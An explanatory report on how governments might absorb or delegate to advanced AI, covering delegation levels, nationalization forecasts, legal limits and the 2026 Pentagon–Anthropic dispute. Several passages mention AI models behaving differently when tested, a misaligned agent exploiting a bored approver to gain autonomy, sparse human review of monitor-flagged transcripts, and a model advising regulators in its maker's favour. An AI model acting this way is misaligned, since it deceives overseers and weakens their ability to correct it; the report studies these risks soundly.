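# Merging government with advanced AI: whether states would give up control, and what that would require

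## What would it mean for a government to merge with advanced AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they can. Some writers expect that states will end up owning AGI, depending on it to govern, or both, chiefly because it could increase their military and economic power.

The idea took shape in discussions of AI safety. From 2024, forum posts and scenarios (narrative forecasts of how AGI might arrive) debated whether the United States government would take charge of AI laboratories. One short forum post, *Governments will take control of AGI before it’s ASI, right?*, argued that a government need not build AGI to control it, because it holds a monopoly on force. (ASI, artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people.) By 2026 the subject was prominent in political news. *THE STATE–AI MERGER*,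 by the newsletter writer thomaster, cites a Reuters report of 2 July 2026 that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had discussed giving the US government a 5% ownership stake. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive told the United Nations Security Council that the technology could move too fast for people to follow or to intervene.

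### Absorption and delegation

"Merger" covers both absorption and delegation. In absorption, a government gains ownership of AI developers and their models, or decision rights over them. This includes nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a company, and soft nationalization, in which the company stays privately owned but the state controls it through rules, contracts and pressure. In delegation, a government lets AI make or carry out decisions that officials used to make.

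A government can absorb AI development without delegating much of its own work to AI, and it can also delegate a great deal to systems it doesn't own. A defence ministry could seize a laboratory, lock its models in a guarded building and use them to design aircraft, but never let an AI system handle a pension claim. A small country with no AI industry could rent a foreign company's model to process its visas, tax returns and benefit payments.

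Recent proposals for AI in public administration involve delegating work to AI, which a ministry could do through a subscription without changing who owns the AI. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could remake ten functional layers of government. *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (World Economic Forum, 2026) discusses software that executes whole administrative workflows. *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (Inter-American Development Bank, 2026) suggests that governments could delegate processes while concentrating on oversight and decision-making.

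Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, use an old division of government into politics (who decides and who makes the rules) and administration (the choices, actions and institutions that carry the rules out). Most proposals for delegating to AI start with administration, but the more alarming forecasts assume that delegation will spread to politics.

### The technical terms

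AGI has no agreed test. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and score AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Bullock and colleagues use a stricter standard, requiring a system to do at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a broad range of mental work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most such definitions, partly because human cognition is not really general either. The exact threshold probably matters less for governments than this dispute suggests, since much official work consists of reading files and applying criteria, which takes much less than AGI.

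A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, which training adjusts repeatedly on the basis of examples (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so absorption depends partly on who has copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) estimates that models whose weights anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and it treats the release of weights as irreversible. If a government took over every leading laboratory tomorrow, models not much weaker than its own would still exist outside its control.

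An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software and accounts someone has given it. While a chatbot can explain the rules for a public tender, an agent can publish the tender, collect the bids and send out the award.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its developers or users intend. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, write that companies have no clear method for training models to do this reliably. It is also hard to test whether a model is aligned, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. When a state is the customer, it can want different things from the developer, so a model aligned with its developer's aims may serve a ministry badly.

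### Formal and effective authority

Officials can keep all their legal powers and still lose control of what happens. The standard account of this is *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997). Formal authority is the legal right to decide, while effective authority, which they call "real authority", is actual influence over decisions, whoever holds that right. They remark that a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

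In their model a superior and a subordinate look for a project to carry out. The superior learns how good the options are with probability E, the subordinate with probability e, and finding out costs each of them effort. An informed superior picks the best project, worth B to her. An uninformed superior approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which is worth on average only a fraction α of B, because the subordinate has preferences of his own. The superior's expected payoff is

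u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of the effort she puts into informing herself. The subordinate effectively decides whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an official who supervises an AI system has time to master one file in ten (E = 0.1), the system has the relevant facts 95% of the time (e = 0.95), and its proposals are worth 90% of the best choice, B (α = 0.9). The system then settles about 86% of cases. Leaving out the cost of effort, the official gets 0.87B, against 0.1B from working alone. If the system is badly aligned (α = 0.5), approving its proposals still yields 0.53B, five times what the official would get alone. In this model, rubber-stamping is a sensible response to being short of time, and telling officials to "stay in the loop" does not change the payoffs.

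The model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never harms the superior on average. That assumption fails for an AI system whose errors or aims could be ruinous, and approving everything it proposes may be worse than doing nothing. Some of the theory also applies poorly to AI. Aghion and Tirole argue that delegation helps because subordinates work harder to find good projects when they need not fear being overruled, but how much searching an AI system does depends mainly on how much computing time someone buys.

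Overload and urgency, two of the conditions they list as shifting effective authority downwards, apply especially strongly to AI. Pistillo and colleagues describe reviewers inside AI companies who receive so much AI output so quickly that they must either approve it without proper review or have more AI review it.

Governments have long dealt with a version of this. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points to administrative agencies, which know more about their fields than the legislatures that create them and sometimes drift from their purpose. Courts that can't judge an agency's expertise can still require it to give its true reasons and consider the whole record. Caputo suggests similar duties for AI. For some technical choices about AI safety, Caputo also suggests having software do the research and an accountable person accept or reject its proposal.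 This keeps formal authority with humans, but whether they also keep effective authority depends on E.

### Five levels of delegation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for operating undersea vehicles remotely. At one level, the computer acts if a human approves, and at the next it acts unless a human stops it in time, according to a presentation at GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade AI agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

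These scales describe people working with machines. For a state one also has to ask who holds the legal right to decide, which gives a slightly different list:

1. AI advises, and an official decides.
2. AI drafts the decision, and an official approves it.
3. AI decides unless an official overrides it.
4. AI decides too fast or too often for officials to review.
5. AI holds final authority in law.

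Suppose a city wants a firm to clean its 60 schools for four years. Alder bids 27 million euros, the lowest price. Birch bids 29 million and has the best record. Cedar bids 31 million.

At Level 1 the city's procurement officer runs the bids through an AI system, which ranks Birch first and flags that Alder's price assumes fewer cleaners than the contract requires. The officer also reads the bids, makes the choice, and can depart from the ranking simply by disagreeing with it. The officer answers for the choice to the head of department and, if Alder sues, helps defend it in court. Even so, advice can have authority in practice. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the consequences of advanced AI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that politicians could cite AI advice to deflect blame, and would look much worse to voters if things went wrong after they rejected advice that everyone knew was the best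 estimate. Shulman presented this mainly as an advantage, because it could help get sound but unpopular policies adopted. For the procurement officer, the risk of blame makes Birch the safe choice even if Alder's bid is better.

At Level 2 the system produces the scores, the written reasons and the award letter to Birch, but nothing is sent until the officer approves it. The officer can refuse, and is answerable for what they sign. An officer has time to reread the bids when there are three such letters a week, but not when there are three hundred. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", and they raise the worse possibility that a misaligned agent could exploit a bored approver to gain more autonomy.

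At Level 3, the system awards the contract to Birch, and the award takes effect after ten days unless someone stops it. An official with the power to override can still change the result, but first needs a reason to open the file. The officer has signed nothing, so the person most clearly responsible for the award is whoever decided that a lack of objections would count as approval.

By Level 4, the system has replaced the single tender with separate jobs, such as a flooded classroom in one school or a week of night cleaning in another. It awards each job within seconds to a firm on a standing list, and makes 9,000 awards a week. Officials can sample past awards, rewrite the scoring rules or switch the system off, but they cannot change an award before the cleaners turn up. Nobody answers for a particular job that went to the wrong firm, although the mayor answers for the system in general.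 Some AI companies supervise their own agents in roughly this way. Drawing on reports by the AI company Anthropic, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, of which people review about 50.

At Level 5, a statute makes the system's award final. No official may set it aside, and a court may check only that the city ran the certified software. Only the legislature can change the result, by changing the law, and that would probably come too late to help Alder. No one is accountable for the award itself, though legislators are accountable for having passed the statute.

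A government can stop at any of these levels, or go back. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable a system is, so a very capable model can stay at Level 1 indefinitely. Pistillo and colleagues see strong pressure toward more autonomy, because once machines do most of a process, the steps that people still perform become the bottleneck. Anthropic reports that around 80% of its AI sessions amount to idle waiting for human input. Pistillo and colleagues' evidence comes from companies competing with one another. A city buying cleaning services has no such rival, though its budget may still push it to automate.

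Delegation becomes a handover when the government can no longer take it back in practice. A higher level on the five-level scale does not always mean a government is closer to that point. A city at Level 4 could return to ordinary tenders within months if it has kept trained procurement staff, while a city at Level 2 that has dismissed everyone able to judge a bid may have already handed over the decision, even if officials still sign off on it.

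### Who receives the control

If a government "cedes control to AI," that control could end up with at least four different parties. The schools contract can illustrate most of them.

Control may pass to the AI system itself if the system is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from the city's, and nobody can notice or correct this.

Control may pass to the company that supplies the system. The supplier sets the price, can withdraw the service, and writes the updates. If a city uses the system for procurement and an update happens to favour large bidders, the city's policy changes without a vote by its councillors. In a sharper example from Shulman, a regulator asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, gets an answer very favourable to OpenAI, and has no good way of knowing whether to trust it.

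Control may also pass to a few people who command the system. A mayor's aide who can edit the scoring rules can steer contracts to a friend without any clerk's cooperation. The AI may be perfectly aligned with the aide's wishes. On a national scale, this resembles what Bullock and colleagues call a "despotic Leviathan", a state whose powers of surveillance and control have outgrown society's ability to restrain it. They worry equally about an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy to private actors with AGI.

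Finally, a government may cede control to an international body that holds the model weights or sets the rules for their use. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* lists an international consortium, a private company and a project led by one government among the possible developers of AGI. It rates the company as the least likely of the three to become a world government in practice, because the company's government starts with far more hard power and can monitor the company and take it over.

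Guarding against one of these recipients can strengthen another. If the state nationalized the supplier of the school-cleaning system, the company would lose its control over the city's contracts to whoever ran the responsible ministry.

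## Why might governments seek control of advanced AI, and why might they not?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast that government will absorb advanced AI development. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness (June 2024), he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily. Aschenbrenner thinks the government is more likely to form a joint venture with laboratories and cloud providers than to employ the researchers directly. The Defense Department would then deal with the laboratories much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

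Forecasts of this kind rest on four premises:

1. AGI would shift military and economic power.
2. States guard their monopoly on force, so they will not leave such power in private hands.
3. States have the legal and coercive means to take control.
4. Warning signs will arrive before it is too late to act.

Together these make it likely that governments will gain some say over the leading AI companies. They are much weaker reasons to think that governments will own those companies or could keep the technology to themselves.

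### Military power and private companies

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the entire US arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. A chief executive who controlled such a system could plausibly overthrow the government without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. Democracies have already decided that elected governments should control armies, so on this view leaving superintelligence to a company would be the radical choice. Aschenbrenner also doubts that any private company could stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing its model weights, and considers this almost enough reason on its own for a government project.

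*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) offers a more general account of when a state should pay special attention to a technology or resource:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the firm making the decision, so firms acting separately will neglect it. "Nationalization" has an unusual meaning in this formula, the degree to which one nation's gain from those externalities is another's loss. Because the factors are multiplied, an asset that scores near zero on any of them is not strategic, however useful it is.

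Frontier AI seems to score highly on all three. If a spy copies a laboratory's weights, the company loses some sales, but its country may lose a military advantage to a rival. The company therefore has too little reason to pay for guards and secure buildings.

A technology can be militarily important without the government needing to take over the industry that makes it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a mid-2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, agrees with him about AI's military importance but disagrees that a government project must follow. It notes that armies need electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet governments mostly buy them. A stealth bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but an enemy who has both still can't build one without the blueprints. The state can therefore leave most of the supply chain open and guard the last few steps.

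Much depends on whether a trained model is more like electricity or a finished weapon. The reply favours the comparison to electricity, because the models of 2024 needed a lot of added software and context before they could do useful work. That evidence is now out of date. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026). In cyber operations, at least, a general-purpose model is now quite close to being a finished weapon.

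### Nuclear weapons and cryptography

Forecasters cite nuclear weapons more than any other precedent. The Manhattan Project was a government programme from the start, and the United States has never authorised a private actor to develop nuclear weapons. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues more broadly that governments have taken authority over every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that materially changed state power, at least in its national security applications. Given that qualification, the pattern would still hold if AI laboratories stayed private and the state controlled only the military uses of their models.

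Cryptography is the standard counterexample. Seth Herd, who wrote the forum post *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?*, has written elsewhere that governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, moderately slowed the spread of missiles, and tried and failed to control cryptography. An encryption program is only information, so anyone who has it can copy it.

A government can probably control who trains the next frontier model for much longer than it can control a model that has leaked. Training a new frontier model takes huge data centres full of advanced chips, which are hard to make and hard to hide. One commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, where isotope enrichment is the difficult step that outsiders can monitor. Once a model's weights leak, anyone who has them can send them around the world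 within hours, as they can an encryption program.

### The means of control

Herd thinks control would be easy to impose. A few armed officials could arrive at a company and announce that the government wants a say in all consequential decisions. If the law did not already allow this, Congress would quickly change it. A commenter replies that technology companies could fight back, because they carry politicians' messages and decide what voters see about them. Herd answers that this applies to Google and Meta but not to OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't control media.

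Governments also have many options short of sending in armed officials. Herd's post recommends a longer analysis of soft nationalization that sorts the US government's options into thirteen groups of policy levers, most of them ranging from ordinary regulation to something close to ownership.

| Lever | Examples, from mild to strong | What it gives a government |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Usage data, inspections, officials stationed in laboratories | Early knowledge of what a company is building |
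| Management | Advisers, board seats, approval of executives | A voice or veto in company decisions |
| Joint projects | Contracts, partnerships, merger into a federal agency | Models made for state purposes |
| Development limits | Reports on training runs, licences, bans | Power to delay or stop a new model |
| Customer limits | Identity checks, blacklists, a state agency as sole distributor | Power over who can use a model |
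| Use limits | Reports, licences for particular uses, prohibitions | Power over what people use it for |
| Computing limits | Chip registries, caps, state-owned data centres | A hold on the main physical input |
| Personnel rules | Security clearances, travel limits, state employment | Fewer leaks, and a hold on key researchers |
| Research controls | Classification, export licences, state-owned patents and secrets | Power over the spread of methods |
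| Cybersecurity rules | Incident reports, compulsory protections, outside audits | Better protection against theft |
| Containment rules | Isolated testing, human approval, off-switches | Ability to stop a dangerous system |
| Shareholding | A minority stake, a share with a veto, a full buyout | Income, votes or ownership |
| Profit and tax rules | Limits on moving profits abroad, windfall taxes, capped returns | Money, but little say over models |

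Many of these forms of control have precedents in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. The government appointed the leadership of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009. It also created the railway company Conrail, which took over the lines of Penn Central and other bankrupt railways in 1976.

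The same analysis gives three main reasons to expect gradual control before any outright takeover. First, frontier AI already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, unlike nuclear research in 1940, and companies such as Google and Microsoft have built their laboratories into the rest of their business. Second, American policymakers mostly believe that private competition produced the country's lead, so they would fear losing it. Third, some combination of lesser controls can probably meet nearly every national security concern, so full nationalization would be a last resort. In one scenario, China develops swarms of autonomous drones, and the US responds with board seats, clearances and permits for advanced chips. The US buys a company outright only in a scenario where a biotechnology startup's model makes it easy to design viruses that target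 particular people.

This account is persuasive but hard to prove wrong. One reader objected that government contracts and basic monitoring are common in many industries that nobody calls nationalized. If every reporting rule counts as soft nationalization, the prediction is bound to come true. A stricter test is whether officials can force a company to release, withhold or change a model.

The Cairo Review describes a similar escalation in three stages. Officials first obtain information about models, then make some training and releases conditional on permission, and then draw the laboratories into classified work with priority access to chips and power. A takeover becomes a serious option only if these stages fail or a crisis occurs. The Review names four developments that could push Washington further along:

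- a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger
- a major training run that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a Chinese breakthrough or a similar geopolitical shock

### Legal limits

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War and must be periodically renewed by Congress, is the main US statute for directing private industry in the name of national defence. In February 2026 the defence secretary threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates the demands a government might make under the act.

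The act clearly lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. It also lets the president require companies to accept contracts and allocate services on conditions the president chooses, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. If officials demand an existing model without the company's contractual restrictions, each side has a reasonable case, though the statute's breadth arguably favours the government. If they demand that a company retrain its model, they are probably asking for a new product, which the text does not clearly cover. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat training choices as expression. But a government doesn't need to win in court if the threat alone changes a company's behaviour, and Rozenshtein suggests that the uncertainty may be partly deliberate.

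A government that took a company's models might also have to pay for them. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires compensation when the state takes private property for public use. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets count as such property, and that trade secrecy is often the only legal protection AI companies have for their weights. The paper concerns rules that force companies to disclose secrets, on which there is little case law, but a seizure would raise the same question with far more money at stake. The clause does not forbid the taking, and governments can sometimes take property without payment in an emergency, so compensation is more of an obstacle in calm times than in the crisis that forecasters have in mind.

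### Talent and speed

A government could win every legal argument for nationalizing an AI company and still end up with a company that has fallen behind. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), the newsletter writer jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier laboratory to imagine how this could happen.

In the thought experiment, the government first forces a laboratory to hand over an existing model, which competitors overtake within three months. It then demands the latest model, finds that it refuses some military tasks, and compels the laboratory to train the refusals out. The work takes twice as long as usual, three or four senior researchers leave, and the remaining teams have to reorganise. Investors start to price in political risk, which makes it harder for the laboratory to pay for the computing power it has already ordered. The government offers loan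 guarantees and asks for board seats and more classified work in return, which slows everything further. It ends up in control of a laboratory that is no longer at the frontier.

The scenario is invented and assumes that the company resists, which not every company would do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately pitched a government ownership stake to officials. But there is some support for the argument about talent. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but still had not caught up when jhallard wrote. Many of the most important researchers are already rich and care about their company's mission, so money and orders have limited effect on them.

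Governments also have trouble seeing what keeps a laboratory ahead, such as how quickly a team learns from failed experiments or which few people it could not do without. Officials can more easily check test scores, audit trails and a company's willingness to sign agreements. A government that rewards what it can measure may therefore get companies that are good at satisfying officials.

jhallard admits that this protection may not last. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, whereas one with 15 executives and largely automated research is more like a defence contractor, and governments know how to handle those. A patient government might gain control simply by waiting until researchers can no longer obstruct it by leaving. The wait could be short, since Anthropic itself wrote in June 2026 that models were getting closer to improving themselves without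 human help.

### Warnings and timing

Aschenbrenner does not expect officials to act promptly. He recalls that in early 2020 they dismissed the danger of Covid, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The government took longer to pursue the atomic bomb. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, it formed a uranium committee, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and received only $6,000. In 1941 the committee ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable for months, and the full-scale effort began only that December.

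These cases are good evidence that governments eventually act, but not that they act in time. The delay over uranium did no harm because no rival was close to a bomb. Governments responded to Covid after the virus had already spread.

Herd's case for optimism is that national security officials will notice AGI even if politicians do not. He has since become more doubtful about timing, and grants that nobody knows whether governments will act early enough to limit the number of AGI projects. If several countries reach similar AI capabilities at about the same time, all of them would have to cooperate. If AGI turns out to need little computing power, even cooperation might not be enough.

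A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* explains how warning could come too late for governments. If AI that can do many ordinary jobs appears several years before AI that can do AI research, and the latter needs far more computing power, governments would see the economic effects of the first and have time to secure the world's large stocks of chips. But if one system can do both, AI can start to improve itself at the time of the first alarming demonstration, and others may have similar systems within a year.

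*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) identifies three developments that could end governments' ability to restrain AI: the spread of advanced chips, algorithms that get more out of each chip, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody may be able to tell when it has become too late to act, so Barnett recommends making cheap preparations now rather than waiting for a clear signal. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, which suggests that a government that waits might have little time to respond.

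### The free-market objection

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a broader case against state control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that officials would choose which firms and technical methods succeed, replacing the trial and error behind American success in computing, and that companies would compete for political favour. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of regulating airlines, found the regulator so captured by the airlines that he helped abolish it. Thierer adds that the United States would lose its advantage over China by copying China's approach, and that officials with influence over AI companies could shape what models tell people, and so censor or distort public debate.

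The concern about speech seems especially serious because it would apply even if the government ran its companies efficiently. Thierer cites a related case in which the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with similar power over an AI company could also pressure it to change its chatbot's answers about an election. Cato Institute (2026) adds that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would reduce the value of a company the government partly owns.

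The argument about competition is weaker at the frontier, where jhallard counts only three or four companies. Thierer also treats small equity stakes and full ownership as versions of the same mistake, but a passive 5% stake would give officials less power over a model than a licensing rule would.

### Why China may steer and not seize

China's leaders have the same military and economic reasons to want control, but they have far more power over private companies. The Cairo Review argues that they therefore have less need to take ownership. Beijing can already influence AI companies through party channels, cybersecurity reviews, compulsory model registration, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power. State-owned enterprises can also build the large computing centres that private laboratories depend on.

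State control could also damage Chinese laboratories. They need elite engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, and a takeover might drive away their best people. Chinese policy documents stress pay reform, recruitment and support for private firms, which suggests that Beijing understands this danger. The Review also finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work, whereas American ones already supply the Pentagon and intelligence agencies.

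Beijing might take tougher measures if an indispensable company resisted its guidance, a model caused a major safety or political incident, or a war over Taiwan threatened its access to chips. It might also do so if US laboratories crossed a dangerous threshold first, or if Chinese companies moved their computing beyond its control. Even then, the Review predicts that Beijing would tighten licensing and issue direct instructions before expropriating companies.

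The United States and China can each cite the other's steps toward controlling AI as a reason for their own. Chinese analysts take the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit national security, while many American analysts regard Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalized. AI executives give governments another reason when they compare their products to nuclear weapons, because the comparison implies that the state should control them.

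### Prediction and judgement

Whether states will seek control of AI is a separate question from whether they should. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, and writes that the project is inevitable but that its quality is not. He also calls the project the only sane option, but a reader can accept his forecast without agreeing with that judgment. Thierer's objections are reasons for officials to hold back, so they count against the forecast only to the extent that officials believe them.

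People can also want state ownership for reasons unrelated to war, even if they don't expect it to happen. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that the government turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially.

Herd thinks that governments will probably pursue AGI but is undecided about whether that would be good. If government control led to fewer projects, there would be fewer chances for someone to lose control of an AGI or misuse one. But it could also give the technology to dangerous leaders and turn a race between companies into a race between hostile states. People who warn officials that AGI is a route to power may persuade them to pursue it, which would make the forecast partly self-fulfilling.

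## How much control have governments taken over AI companies?

In the summer of 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models for nearly three weeks and delayed the general release of OpenAI's by about two weeks. The government owned neither company, and it had failed to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use.

A government can gain four rights over a privately owned model: to see it before release, to use it, to delay its release, and to set the limits on what it may do. The five main American steps since 2023 affected these rights to different degrees, and three of those steps have ended.

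| Date | Step | Right that moved to the state | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Compulsory reporting by developers | To see test results and computing plans | Ended January 2025 |
| February–March 2026 | Pentagon measures against Anthropic | None over Claude itself, but a power to exclude suppliers that keep their own limits | Partly in force, with a rehearing request pending |
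| June 2026 | Executive order on early access | To see a model up to 30 days early, if the developer agrees | Framework finished in August but unpublished |
| June 2026 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | To withdraw a model, with some say over its limits | Lifted after 18 days |
| June–July 2026 | Staggered release of GPT-5.6 | To delay a model and approve its first customers | Ended with the public launch on 9 July |

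### The 2023 reporting rules

The first compulsory step was President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which relied on the Defense Production Act. According to The Cairo Review, developers of powerful models had to give the government their safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. They did not need permission to release a model.

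President Trump rescinded the requirement on his first day back in office, in January 2025. After that, officials needed the developer's consent to see an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI later did the same. The department published a page announcing that the three companies had joined but soon took it down. The Cairo Review attributes the removal to a continuing argument inside government over its role.

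### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how the relationship broke down. Anthropic had gained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

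In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law predated what AI had made possible. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

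The best argument for the Pentagon's position comes from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a company should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations, because elected officials, not suppliers, answer for wars. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason to punish a company for refusing.

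Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

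Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The Treasury, the State Department and many other civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days.

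Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the justification in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that its leadership had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Media reports in the court record link the second complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use. In a later declaration, Michael also said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits if officials phoned for permission in real time. If that is accurate, it is the closest the record comes to the veto that officials complained about. Yet on 4 March, two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language: "I think we are very close here."

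### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two separate laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation were all unlawful. The 2010 law at issue in the case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed systems. The government's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that officials distrusted the company because it had criticized them in the press. Lin held that this was retaliation for protected speech, but said the Pentagon could still choose its suppliers.

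On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas read the 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person", whatever their motives, may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Anthropic said it had no remote off-switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", limit the law to deceptive acts, and that Anthropic had enforced its terms openly.

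The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with how Lin read the narrower law. But Lin and the appeals court disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that officials wanted to punish a critic, while the appeals court found that officials excluded a company for refusing a contract term they considered essential.

The appeals ruling could affect other AI developers too, because they all shape their models through training. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks apply equally to Claude's competitors. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

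For now, the Pentagon is allowed to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

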